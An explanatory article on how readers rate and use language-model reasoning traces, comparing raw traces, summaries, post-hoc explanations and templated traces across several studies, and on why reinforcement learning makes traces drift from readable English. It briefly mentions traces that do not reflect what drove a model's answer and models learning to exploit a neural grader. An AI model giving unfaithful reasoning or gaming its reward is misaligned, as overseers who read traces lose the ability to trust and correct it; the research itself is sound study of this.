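# How people judge the readability and usefulness of language-model reasoning traces

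## Reasoning traces and the ways people are asked to judge them

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Until 2024, most chat systems began their answers immediately. Reasoning models first generate an intermediate text, often much longer than the answer, in which they restate the question, try approaches, check results and abandon approaches that fail. OpenAI released an early model of this kind in 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose full traces anyone can read.

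People read traces to decide whether to believe an answer or to find where it went wrong. Those who oversee AI systems also read them for signs that a model is doing something it should not. All these uses assume people can follow the text and learn from it, and since 2025 several research groups have tested that assumption with readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that the traces that worked best for training other models were mostly the ones readers rated least interpretable. How much such a result means depends on which text the readers saw and what the researchers asked them to do with it.

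### From a few lines to thousands of words

The older way to get visible reasoning is to prompt for it. A user adds an instruction such as "let's think step by step", and the model writes a few steps before its conclusion. These steps are part of the answer, written for the person who asked the question. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate such texts in six layouts, on school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The texts averaged just under four steps.

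Raw traces come from models that developers train with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. Nobody grades the intermediate text for order, clarity or even truth. Attempts that include a second calculation or a change of method tend to end correctly more often because they have more chances to recover from a mistake, so training makes them more common. This is the usual explanation of why traces grow long.

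Reasoning traces can be very long. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. At the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token, 25,000 tokens is nearly 19,000 words, the length of a short novella.

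*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces R1's full trace for one multiple-choice integral, which runs to several hundred words. R1 restated the problem and its options, recalled a symmetry rule that makes the integral easier, stopped to check whether the rule always holds, derived it from scratch, integrated by parts twice and reached the right option. It then went over the conditions for the rule again and finished with remarks on the required output format. Much of this is no use to a person who wants to know why the answer is right, though a careful checker would look for the derivation of the rule.

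### Four kinds of text

Studies of trace reading use four kinds of text, and a result about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A **raw trace** is the trace as the model generated it. A **trace summary** is a shorter text, usually written by another model, that condenses a raw trace for readers. Bhambri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compress R1's traces to under 100 words. Palod and colleagues gave the same model a limit of 250 words. Their summary of the integral states the symmetry rule without deriving it and skips the integration with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". The summary is far easier to read than the trace, but readers can check much less of the reasoning.

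A **post-hoc explanation** is a justification written after the answer is known. The label covers two different kinds of text. Bhambri and colleagues gave a model the problem, R1's trace and the answer, told it that the answer was correct, and asked for a clear explanation. Palod and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a sister model of R1, only the question and the predicted answer, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The first kind of explanation can draw on the trace, while the second is a new argument for an answer the model was given.

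A **templated trace** is generated by a rule and has steps that a program can check. Bhambri and colleagues, who call these "correct traces", worked with questions about overlapping events in a person's life, such as which post someone held while living in a certain city. For each question, a program picked one or more relevant facts from the accompanying passage and used them as the reasoning. Such traces are short and accurate by construction, but they exist only for tasks simple enough to have a rule.

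Legibility is how easily a reader can follow any of these texts. A legible text may still be false, or it may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the model's answer. When Anthropic first displayed the thinking of its Claude models in 2025, it warned that models' decisions very often depend on factors that do not appear in the displayed text.

### What current products display

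People who read raw traces mostly use open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the gpt-oss models write the raw trace to an "analysis" channel, separate from the final answer, where whoever runs the model can read it.

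OpenAI hides the raw reasoning traces of its hosted models. According to the company's current developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, although customers pay for them. Developers can get a summary instead. OpenAI announced access to summaries in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which dates from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models. Contributors to a thread on the company's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quote an API reference in which the summary is optional and can be set to "auto", "concise" or "detailed". In ChatGPT, the reasoning typically sits in a drop-down element that users may not open.

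Anthropic has gradually stopped showing its models' raw reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. No setting now returns the raw trace, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current API documentation. A separate model writes the summaries, and the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking text unless developers request it. Several of these models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. These rules apply to the API, and users of the Claude app may see something different.

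The evidence for Google is second-hand. Palod and colleagues list Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. They base this on Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, so newer Gemini models may behave differently.

These policies limit which traces researchers can study. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compares full traces with summaries. GPT-5 offered only summaries, so the researchers took the full traces from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open models. To help separate the effect of format from differences between the models, they chose test questions on which both models scored five out of ten. Even so, the two models' texts may differ in more than length. In other studies, researchers generated the summaries with their own prompts, and the summarisers in commercial products may do better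 or worse.

### Opinions and behaviour

Researchers who show people reasoning traces collect two kinds of evidence, and the difference matters for nearly every finding in this field. **Opinion measures** record what readers report about a text or themselves, while **behaviour measures** record how readers use the text on a task with a right answer.

Researchers usually measure opinions with an agreement scale, often called a Likert scale. Participants read a statement and pick a number, commonly from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 or 7 for "strongly agree". Bhambri and colleagues used a five-point scale and had participants rate, for example, whether they could follow each step without confusion and whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. They grouped two statements under faithfulness, one about missing steps and the other about consistency with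 the facts in the passage. Neither statement measures what the model relied on, which readers could not have determined from the text. Such scores measure rated faithfulness, which is a reader's opinion.

Several studies measure the effort of reading with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed in 1988. It divides workload into mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well participants think the task went. Participants rate each component on a 100-point range in steps of five, according to *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023). In the full version, they also judge how much each component mattered, and those judgments weight the total. Many researchers skip the weights and use the "raw" index, whose average can differ considerably from the weighted one in particular cases, according to *Investigating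 the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025). Bhambri and colleagues asked only about mental demand, effort and frustration, on a five-point scale, once at the end of the session. Their workload figures are therefore not comparable with the 0–100 scores that Fernandes and colleagues report.

Behavioural measures require researchers to know which answers are correct. In the simplest measure, acceptance, participants see an answer, with or without a trace, and say whether it is correct. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and paid a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment. They computed false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A person who calls every answer correct will accept all the right ones, so researchers separate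 sensitivity, how well a reader tells right answers from wrong ones, from bias, how readily the reader calls any answer correct.

A harder task is to locate an error. Lim and colleagues planted a single mistake, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicts the problem, in otherwise correct traces and asked participants to pick the faulty step or say there was none. They scored participants separately on finding the planted step and on reporting errors in traces that had none. A third task is to predict what the model relied on. An experimenter can remove a hint or a fact, rerun the model to see whether its answer changes, and then test whether people who read the trace can guess if it did.

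| Study | Readers | Opinions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | 100 | Five-point ratings of the trace; three workload items | None |
| Palod and colleagues | 25 in each of five groups | Seven-point trust and confidence; yes/no helpfulness | Accepting or rejecting eight answers |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 | Five-point reliance, intention to verify and ease of understanding; preferred format | Locating a planted error |
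| Fernandes and colleagues | 559 | Five-point trust; usefulness on a slider; full NASA-TLX | Solving ten logic problems with AI help |

Some measures fall between the two kinds. Fernandes and colleagues had participants estimate how many of the ten problems they had solved. The estimate is an opinion, but the researchers could check it against the actual score.

An invented example shows how people's opinion of a trace can differ from their behaviour. A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by a quarter and later cuts the new price by a quarter. Asked what the coat costs now, a model generates this trace: "A quarter of £80 is £20, so the first change brings the coat to £100. The second change is also a quarter, in the opposite direction. Equal changes in opposite directions cancel, so the coat costs £80 again."

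The coat costs £75, not £80, because the cut applies to £100. A reader could still reasonably rate this text highly, since the steps are easy to follow, use the facts in the question and have no obvious gap. A reader who accepted £80 would fail the acceptance task, and on the error-location task would have to pick out the last sentence, which is the smoothest of the three. Suppose the trace had instead read: "Up to 100. Back to 80? No, a quarter of 100 is 25. So 75." This version is choppier and would probably get lower ratings, but it reaches the right price and shows the reader where the mistake is easy to make.

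People rate a trace by how it reads, but catching a mistake in it can require a calculation that the text doesn't prompt. Similarly, a low workload score may mean that the trace was clear or that the reader never checked it. Data from Lim and colleagues suggest a similar mismatch between preference and accuracy. The most popular layout, a plan followed by its execution, received 26% of preference votes but produced false alarms on 19.2% of clean traces, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step text. Each of the 50 participants searched only one problem for errors, so the gap comes from a handful of judgments.

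## Reader ratings of four trace formats compared with their value for training models

Developers use reasoning traces to train models as well as to show people how a model reached its answer. In **fine-tuning on traces**, they train an existing model further on examples that each contain a question, a trace and an answer. Researchers call this distillation when a stronger model wrote the traces, and it can pass some of a large model's skill to a small one with relatively little compute. Although the traces are in ordinary English, the ones people find clearest may not be the ones a model learns best from.

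Bhambri and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning small models on each of the four formats, measuring the models' accuracy, and collecting people's ratings of the same formats. They reported the results in the August 2025 preprint and again in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), which adds an experiment with deliberately wrong traces. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the final version of that paper in July 2026.

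### The task and its templated traces

The questions came from CoTemp QA, a benchmark that Su and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each question asks about overlapping events in a person's life and comes with a list of dated facts. Bhambri and colleagues used 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing.

One passage lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan. He worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The passage also places him at Bishop's University and an English hospital trust from 1972 to 1975, and at a Royal Air Force college for one month in 1959. The question is which other employer he had while he worked for Haigazian University. The answer is the museum, the only other employer whose dates cover 1965 and 1966. Before fine-tuning, the two smallest models in the study both answered "Bishop's University".

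The templated trace for this question has two parts. The first is a label for how the two periods relate, which in this benchmark can be "equal", "overlap", "during" or "mix". Here it is "during", because the university job falls inside the museum job. The second is a copy of the museum entry from the passage. The trace contains no comparison of dates, and the copied entry already includes the answer.

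### One answer in four formats

Bhambri and colleagues print the Hasratyan question only with templated traces. They print all four formats for the five questions that people rated. One of those questions asks which position Gilbert Collard, a French politician, held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The expected answer is general secretary, his post in the National Rally party.

R1's raw trace for this question is about 320 words long. R1 identified when Collard entered the European Parliament, found that both his party membership and his post as general secretary covered that period, and treated both as possible answers. It noted that the question uses the singular "position" and chose general secretary because that is a leadership role. It also flagged two entries, which make Collard an Anglican bishop and a shadow secretary, as apparent errors in the data.

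The summary is about 80 words long. It keeps the dates and the conclusion but omits the doubts about the data. It also adds a claim that is not in the R1 trace, that Collard joined another party, Reconquête, after his time in the European Parliament. The R1 trace dates both events to 2022 but does not give their order.

The post-hoc explanation is about 200 words long and reads much like a shorter R1 trace. It opens with "Alright, let me break down how I arrived at the answer" and goes through the dates again, repeating the remark about implausible entries. The explanations for other questions include guesses about the reader's motives. The one about Stine Bosse, a Danish executive, suggests that the user may be testing the model's ability to work through timelines.

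The templated trace takes 40 words, for the label "during" and the entry about the general secretary.

R1 settled on the same facts as the templated trace for all five questions, but the explanations did so for only four. The fifth question asks what Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau, a nineteenth-century Canadian politician, did while he sat in the House of Commons. R1 and the templated trace both give two overlapping posts, Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. According to the explanation, nobody can sit in both chambers of parliament, so only the premiership counts. People who rated explanations therefore read an argument for a different answer on one of the five questions.

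It is also unclear which models generated the texts that people rated. Bhambri and colleagues describe the texts as R1's traces and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of those traces, but their appendix gives the examples the heading "Trace generated by model after SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). If the heading is accurate, participants read the fine-tuned models' imitations of these texts.

### Which format trained models best

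The researchers fine-tuned four open models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. All four are far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion.

To build the training sets, Bhambri and colleagues had R1 answer the training questions and kept only the responses with correct final answers. GPT-4o-mini then turned the remaining traces into summaries and explanations. The templated traces came from the separate, program-generated dataset. The researchers trained each model on its training set for three passes and then tested it on the 950 test questions.

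Training on R1's raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, all except Qwen3-8B. The gain was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. Models trained on templated traces did worst, and those trained on summaries and explanations came in between.

### How people rated the formats

For the ratings, Bhambri and colleagues recruited 25 people in the United States for each format through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants earned $12 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes. About half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 20–30% had a master's degree and 10–15% had a doctorate. Everyone saw the same five questions, each with the facts, the model's answer and a trace in one format. They rated six statements after each question and answered three workload questions at the end.

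| Statement or question (scale of 1 to 5) | R1 raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Templated trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
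| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's raw traces were rated worst on every measure, scoring at least 0.8 points below every other format on each of the six statements. Their scores were still above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so readers on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that they could follow R1, though they reported close to the maximum workload for doing so. The traces were the least interpretable of the four formats, but these readers didn't find them incomprehensible.

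Templated traces scored highest on all six statements, although they nearly tied with summaries on understanding the reasoning (4.56 against 4.55). But their readers reported more effort (2.86) than readers of summaries (2.39) or explanations (2.17), and summaries caused the least frustration. Templated traces may take more effort because they contain the right fact but don't compare any dates, so readers who want to check the answer have to compare the dates themselves. The same readers gave the traces 4.72 for having no major gaps.

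Bhambri and colleagues tested the differences with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of another. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the person from one chosen group gave the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. For predictability, the ability to anticipate the next steps, U was 176.5 in the comparison of R1 with templated traces. The R1 reader therefore gave the higher rating in about 28% of pairs and the templated-trace reader in about 72%, with ties split evenly. If the formats made no difference, each figure would be close to 50%. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology, but the two groups' ratings still overlapped.

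### Problems with the published numbers

Both papers describe the scores in the table as medians. The median of a set of whole numbers is either a whole number or halfway between two, so 3.48 and 4.65 cannot be medians of individual answers. The abstract of the ACL paper calls the same scores averages, which is more plausible. Even as averages, the workload figures don't fit 25 answers per group. Each person answered those questions once, and an average of 25 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.04, but neither 4.65 nor 2.31 is. Slightly uneven groups, such as 26 people for R1 traces, 23 for summaries and 24 for explanations, would fit the figures for those formats, but no group size near 25 fits all three figures for templated traces.

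Some test results conflict with these averages. If R1 readers averaged 4.65 on mental demand and summary readers averaged 2.87, the R1 reader could have reported the lower demand in at most about 32% of pairs of one R1 reader and one summary reader, counting ties as half, however the individual answers were spread. The U statistic of 237.5 in the preprint implies 38%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in mental demand between R1 traces and summaries (p = 0.055) or between R1 traces and explanations (p = 0.21). In the ACL paper they nevertheless write that R1 traces imposed a higher cognitive load than the other formats across all comparisons.

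The preprint and its project page also contain smaller inconsistencies. For frustration, the comparison of R1 with templated traces has a U of 176.5 in the preprint's text and 102.5 in its table. For predictability, the preprint reports a p-value of 0.00022, but a U of 176.5 with 25 people per group corresponds to about 0.008 before any adjustment for ties. Many tied ratings could explain part of that difference. On the project page, Bhambri and colleagues compare an interpretability score of 3.39 for R1 with 4.86 for templated traces, but 3.39 is an average over all six statements and 4.86 is the templated traces' best score on a single one. The templated traces' average over the six statements is 4.77, so the gap is still large.

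R1's traces were last on all nine lines by such wide margins that none of this reverses their ranking. But the exact sizes of the differences and the p-values deserve little weight until someone reanalyses the individual answers.

### Training on deliberately wrong traces

The companion experiment tested whether a trace has to be correct to be useful for training. For each question, the researchers built a wrong templated trace from an incorrect label and one or more irrelevant facts, and paired it with the correct answer. They compared models trained on these examples with models trained on correct templated traces and models trained on questions and answers alone.

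They also ran this comparison on MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with long passages from web pages, and bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles from Facebook. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
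| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

In the first row, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% after learning from wrong traces, 11 points more than after learning from correct ones. The gap is about 105 of the 950 questions, far too many to be explained by the choice of test questions. The 3.6-point lead of wrong traces over no traces is less certain, because the choice of questions in a test of this size gives such a difference an error of roughly two points, and a second training run might shift the result further.

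On the Hasratyan question, Llama-3.2-1B gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia, after writing a wrong trace. The model had been trained on wrong traces, and it labelled the relation "overlap" and twice copied the entry about the Royal Air Force college in 1959. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on correct traces, copied the museum entry but chose the wrong label, "equal". Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learn the form of the trace and ignore its meaning.

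Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the table's seven rows, including both MARCO rows and the row for the largest model, so the pattern does not hold throughout. The researchers took the Llama-3.1-8B result as confirmation that their conclusions extend to larger models, although the order of the results had reversed, with the model doing worse after learning from wrong traces. Across the table, templated traces seldom helped. Models that learned from correct traces beat those that learned without traces only on MARCO, and for Llama-3.2-1B the advantage was 0.3 points.

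The models also learned the templates badly. After learning from correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B chose the right label in 47% of its traces on CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 60%. All three would have done better by always writing "during", the right label for about 65% of the test questions. The label therefore can't have been much of a guide to the answer, and wrong labels may even have misled models that had learned to rely on their own traces.

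By the researchers' scoring, models trained on wrong traces still generated partly correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B identified the relevant fact in 57% of its CoTemp QA traces, and Llama-3.2-1B did so in 74%. On MARCO, both models scored higher on this step after training on wrong traces than after training on correct ones. Either the models often did not follow the false pattern they were trained on, or the scoring gave credit for partial matches. In both cases, the comparison between models trained on "correct" and "wrong" traces is less clear-cut than those labels suggest.

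Bhambri and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the correctness of a trace and the correctness of the answer are independent. They support it with a chi-squared test, which measures whether two yes-or-no properties occur together more often than expected by chance. The test found no significant link for the two small models after training on wrong traces, and the researchers conclude that the hypothesis of independence "is correct". But failing to find a link does not show that there is none. They also ran the test only on models trained on traces designed to be unrelated to the answer, where a link was least likely to appear.

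Their headline figure has a similar problem. In the abstract they write that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems, and on the project page this becomes "only 28% of the time". The first wording describes a share of all test problems, but the second suggests a share of correct traces. If a model writes a fully correct trace for 47% of problems and gets both the trace and the answer right for 28%, its correct traces lead to correct answers about 60% of the time. To tell whether correct traces help, one would also need to know how often the model answers correctly after a faulty trace.

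The wrong-trace result has some support from outside question answering. Bhambri and colleagues cite a study by Valmeekam and others that trained models from scratch to solve mazes. The traces came from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so a program could check every step. The researchers again found only a loose relationship between valid traces and correct solutions, and accuracy held up when they trained models on traces swapped between problems. This makes it less likely that the wrong-trace result is specific to one benchmark, although both studies come from the same research group.

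### From two rankings to one conclusion

In the human study, people found R1's raw traces on simple date questions harder to follow and more tiring than shorter texts that support the same answers. In the fine-tuning study, R1's traces were the best training material for three of four small models. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the traces people find interpretable differ from the traces that suit models, and they recommend designing the two separately. That conclusion is plausible, but their experiments can't isolate interpretability as the reason for either result.

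The four formats differ in length and content as well as readability. R1's trace about Collard is eight times as long as the templated one and compares the dates of several posts, while the template has only a label and a fact. A small model might learn more from R1's trace because it works through the comparisons, and a person might rate it lower because it is longer. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers could write traces that contain all of R1's comparisons in a tidy order and check whether these keep the training advantage and get higher ratings. They could also pad templated traces to R1's length.

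The training sets also differed in which questions they covered. R1's traces, and the summaries and explanations made from them, covered only questions R1 had answered correctly. The templated dataset did not depend on R1's success, so it probably included questions that R1 got wrong, some of which may have had ambiguous or faulty reference answers. Filtering out such questions could improve a training set whatever the format of its traces.

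Four formats are also very few for judging how ratings relate to training value. If the two were unrelated, the format best for training would still be rated lowest, and the one worst for training rated highest, about one time in twelve. The four models add less independent evidence than their number suggests because they all learned from the same texts. One of them also did not show this pattern.

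The choice of task also limits the result. Models barely need a trace to answer CoTemp QA questions. Llama-3.1-8B reached 82.9% after training on questions and answers alone, slightly more than with correct templated traces. The task involves reading a list and comparing dates, which is very different from the mathematics and programming problems for which developers built reasoning models. On harder problems, both models and readers may depend much more on a sound trace, and readers might find that a 40-word trace leaves out the part they need. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on simple questions, and suggest that later studies use experts to rate traces for mathematics and coding.

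The study used traces from only one reasoning model, R1. Some of what people disliked came from R1's habits, such as writing out guesses about what the user wants. The study doesn't show whether another model's traces would be easier or harder to read.

Each participant saw only one format, which prevented direct comparisons from influencing the scores but left each group to decide for itself what a 4 or a 5 meant. Bhambri and colleagues told all four groups that the text was a step-by-step explanation of how the model had reached its answer. Readers would expect such an explanation to be brief and orderly, and R1's trace does not meet that standard, whether or not its content is sound. The participants rated only five questions, all of the same kind, so the differences between formats may partly reflect those questions.

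Participants also only had to rate the traces. They didn't have to decide whether an answer was right, find a mistake or solve anything, whereas Fernandes and colleagues had people work through problems with the traces in front of them. All of R1's traces and all the templated ones supported the benchmark's answer, so a high rating could never count as a failure to spot an error. The templated trace for Hasratyan would probably score as well if it quoted the museum entry with altered dates, because a reader would have to check the list of facts to notice the change.

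Bhambri and colleagues may have collected ratings of such false traces. They report 100 participants in four groups in the preprint's abstract and methods, but 125 in five groups in its introduction. The appendix of the ACL paper has a fifth version of each of the five questions, with a wrong templated trace. One such trace cites Collard's membership of the Socialist Party from 1969 to 1992 as the fact that answers the question. Neither paper's table of ratings includes this version. If a fifth group did rate it, their scores would show whether readers rate a neat trace lower when its content is false.

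## Why reasoning traces become hard to read, and what it costs to make them readable

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which mixed languages within a single response and wrote text that people struggled to follow. DeepSeek then changed the training to correct this and produced R1, which is more readable, though its traces still came last in the ratings that Bhambri and colleagues collected. The difficulty of reading both models' traces is an unintended result of how reinforcement learning assigns credit.

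### How a reward for the answer shapes the text before it

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this training for a model with one trillion parameters. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.

Training then compares the attempts with one another, commonly by scoring each one as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 use the markers correctly. Counting only the point for the answer, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, in proportion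 to these scores.

All the tokens in an attempt share one score, so a digression gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. A habit spreads if it is more common in correct attempts than in wrong ones. If three of the four correct attempts include a recheck, but only three of the twelve wrong ones do, the scores of those six attempts add up to about +3.5, and training reinforces rechecking. If an aside appears in two of the correct attempts and six of the wrong ones, the scores cancel out and training does nothing to remove it. Nor does training remove a switch from English to Chinese, or an abbreviation that no reader would recognise, if it is equally common in correct and wrong attempts.

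The training method can further encourage long traces. In the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues added up the adjustments over all the tokens in an attempt without dividing by its length, so a long correct attempt changed the model more than a short one. They chose this deliberately because a model without reasoning training tends to write short responses. The traces grew longer, but they also filled with redundant steps and circular arguments. In a test with a smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens produced much longer responses but only a marginal gain in reward.

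Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the argument in mathematical form. They write the expected reward as the probability that a model π gives the right answer y to a question x, which is a sum over every possible trace z:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

When training rewards only the final answer, a model could replace all its traces with others that lead to the right answer equally often and receive the same reward. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training therefore sets no upper limit on how far a model's text can move away from human language, a change they call language drift. Fine-tuning on written examples does set a limit, because it penalises the model for departing from their wording.

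Drift will not necessarily happen just because nothing limits it. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to what the model could already do, so a model that starts out writing ordinary English may keep writing it. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears mainly when the task is new to the model, so it has to find new behaviour, including new ways of writing.

They tested this on school mathematics problems with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training each one with reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning on worked solutions. To measure legibility, they gave other small models the opening part of a trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems at the start, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to predict than those from fine-tuning.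 Qwen's showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, by the researchers' estimate, and mostly had to learn to stop after giving its answer.

The result fits the hypothesis but rests on only three models. After reinforcement learning, Llama solved 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%, so most of their traces led to wrong answers. Such a trace may be hard to predict because the reasoning is confused, even if the language is normal. Sullivan and Koller partly addressed this by also comparing models with similar accuracy, and found much the same result. One of their examples of drift is a trace that mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could just as well be an ordinary mistake.

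### How traces differ from people thinking aloud

Traces might be hard to follow simply because reasoning is messy, whether a person or a model does it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The researchers recruited people on Prolific to think aloud while solving 30 problems that require no expertise, and transcribed 1,346 recordings. They collected 450 traces from 15 open models on the same problems, and also analysed a larger set of 192,212 model traces with no human counterpart. GPT-4.1 marked each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting a goal, checking a step or breaking a problem into parts.

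One problem concerns a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person. A participant wrote 285 words about it and concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant explained why quick replies mattered to them and said they might later have to reflect on whether the friendship met their needs. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, reached the same conclusion in 744 words. Its trace began with a remark about needing to figure out what was going on, then analyzed the situation as an outside observer would.

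After adjusting for length, Li and colleagues found 25 of the 28 elements more often in the models' traces than in people's think-aloud transcripts. People commented more on their circumstances and on the limits of their own knowledge. Part of the difference may arise because people who think aloud leave well-practised steps unsaid. A transcript could therefore be harder to follow than a model's trace, but the researchers did not ask readers to rate either.

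The clearest finding is that people's reasoning usually lost its coherence when they went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, human transcripts scored 1.81 for coherence when they ended in a correct answer and 1.02 when they ended in a wrong one. People who were struggling also sometimes said so, remarking that they were not good at this type of problem. Models' wrong traces were nearly as coherent as their correct ones, with a gap of only 0.18, although the wrong ones contained far less checking. A reader who uses confusion as a warning sign would get much less warning from a model.

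Models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems than on problems with a definite answer, while people checked about equally often on both. Li and colleagues connect this to training on verifiable rewards. This training rewards rechecking when a program can confirm that the answer improved, but not when the question is open-ended, such as one about a friendship.

These comparisons depend a good deal on the data. An earlier version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which used only 54 human transcripts, reported in its abstract that people showed more abstraction and conceptual processing than models. With 1,346 transcripts, both are more common in the models' traces. A language model also assigned the labels, and it may recognise an element more easily in another model's explicit prose than in transcribed speech.

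### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it worked examples first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports strong reasoning but "poor readability, and language mixing", and attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. The mixing is also consistent with the reward, which did not favour one language over another.

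To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these were R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had filtered and corrected. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for language consistency. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this reward as a fixed rule, like the rewards for accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade the text at this stage because models can learn to exploit such a grader.

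DeepSeek reported that the language rule caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" and accepted the loss because the output was more readable, according to the passages quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The passages don't give the size of the loss, and it can't be calculated from the final scores of R1 and R1-Zero, because R1, the more readable model, also received more training and different data. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1 scored 79.8%. R1-Zero scored 71.0% according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and 77.9% in the table that Tang and colleagues compiled.

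DeepSeek credits the conversational examples with better performance than R1-Zero's, though the gain may have come from features of the examples other than their readability. The other measure that made R1 more readable slightly reduced accuracy.

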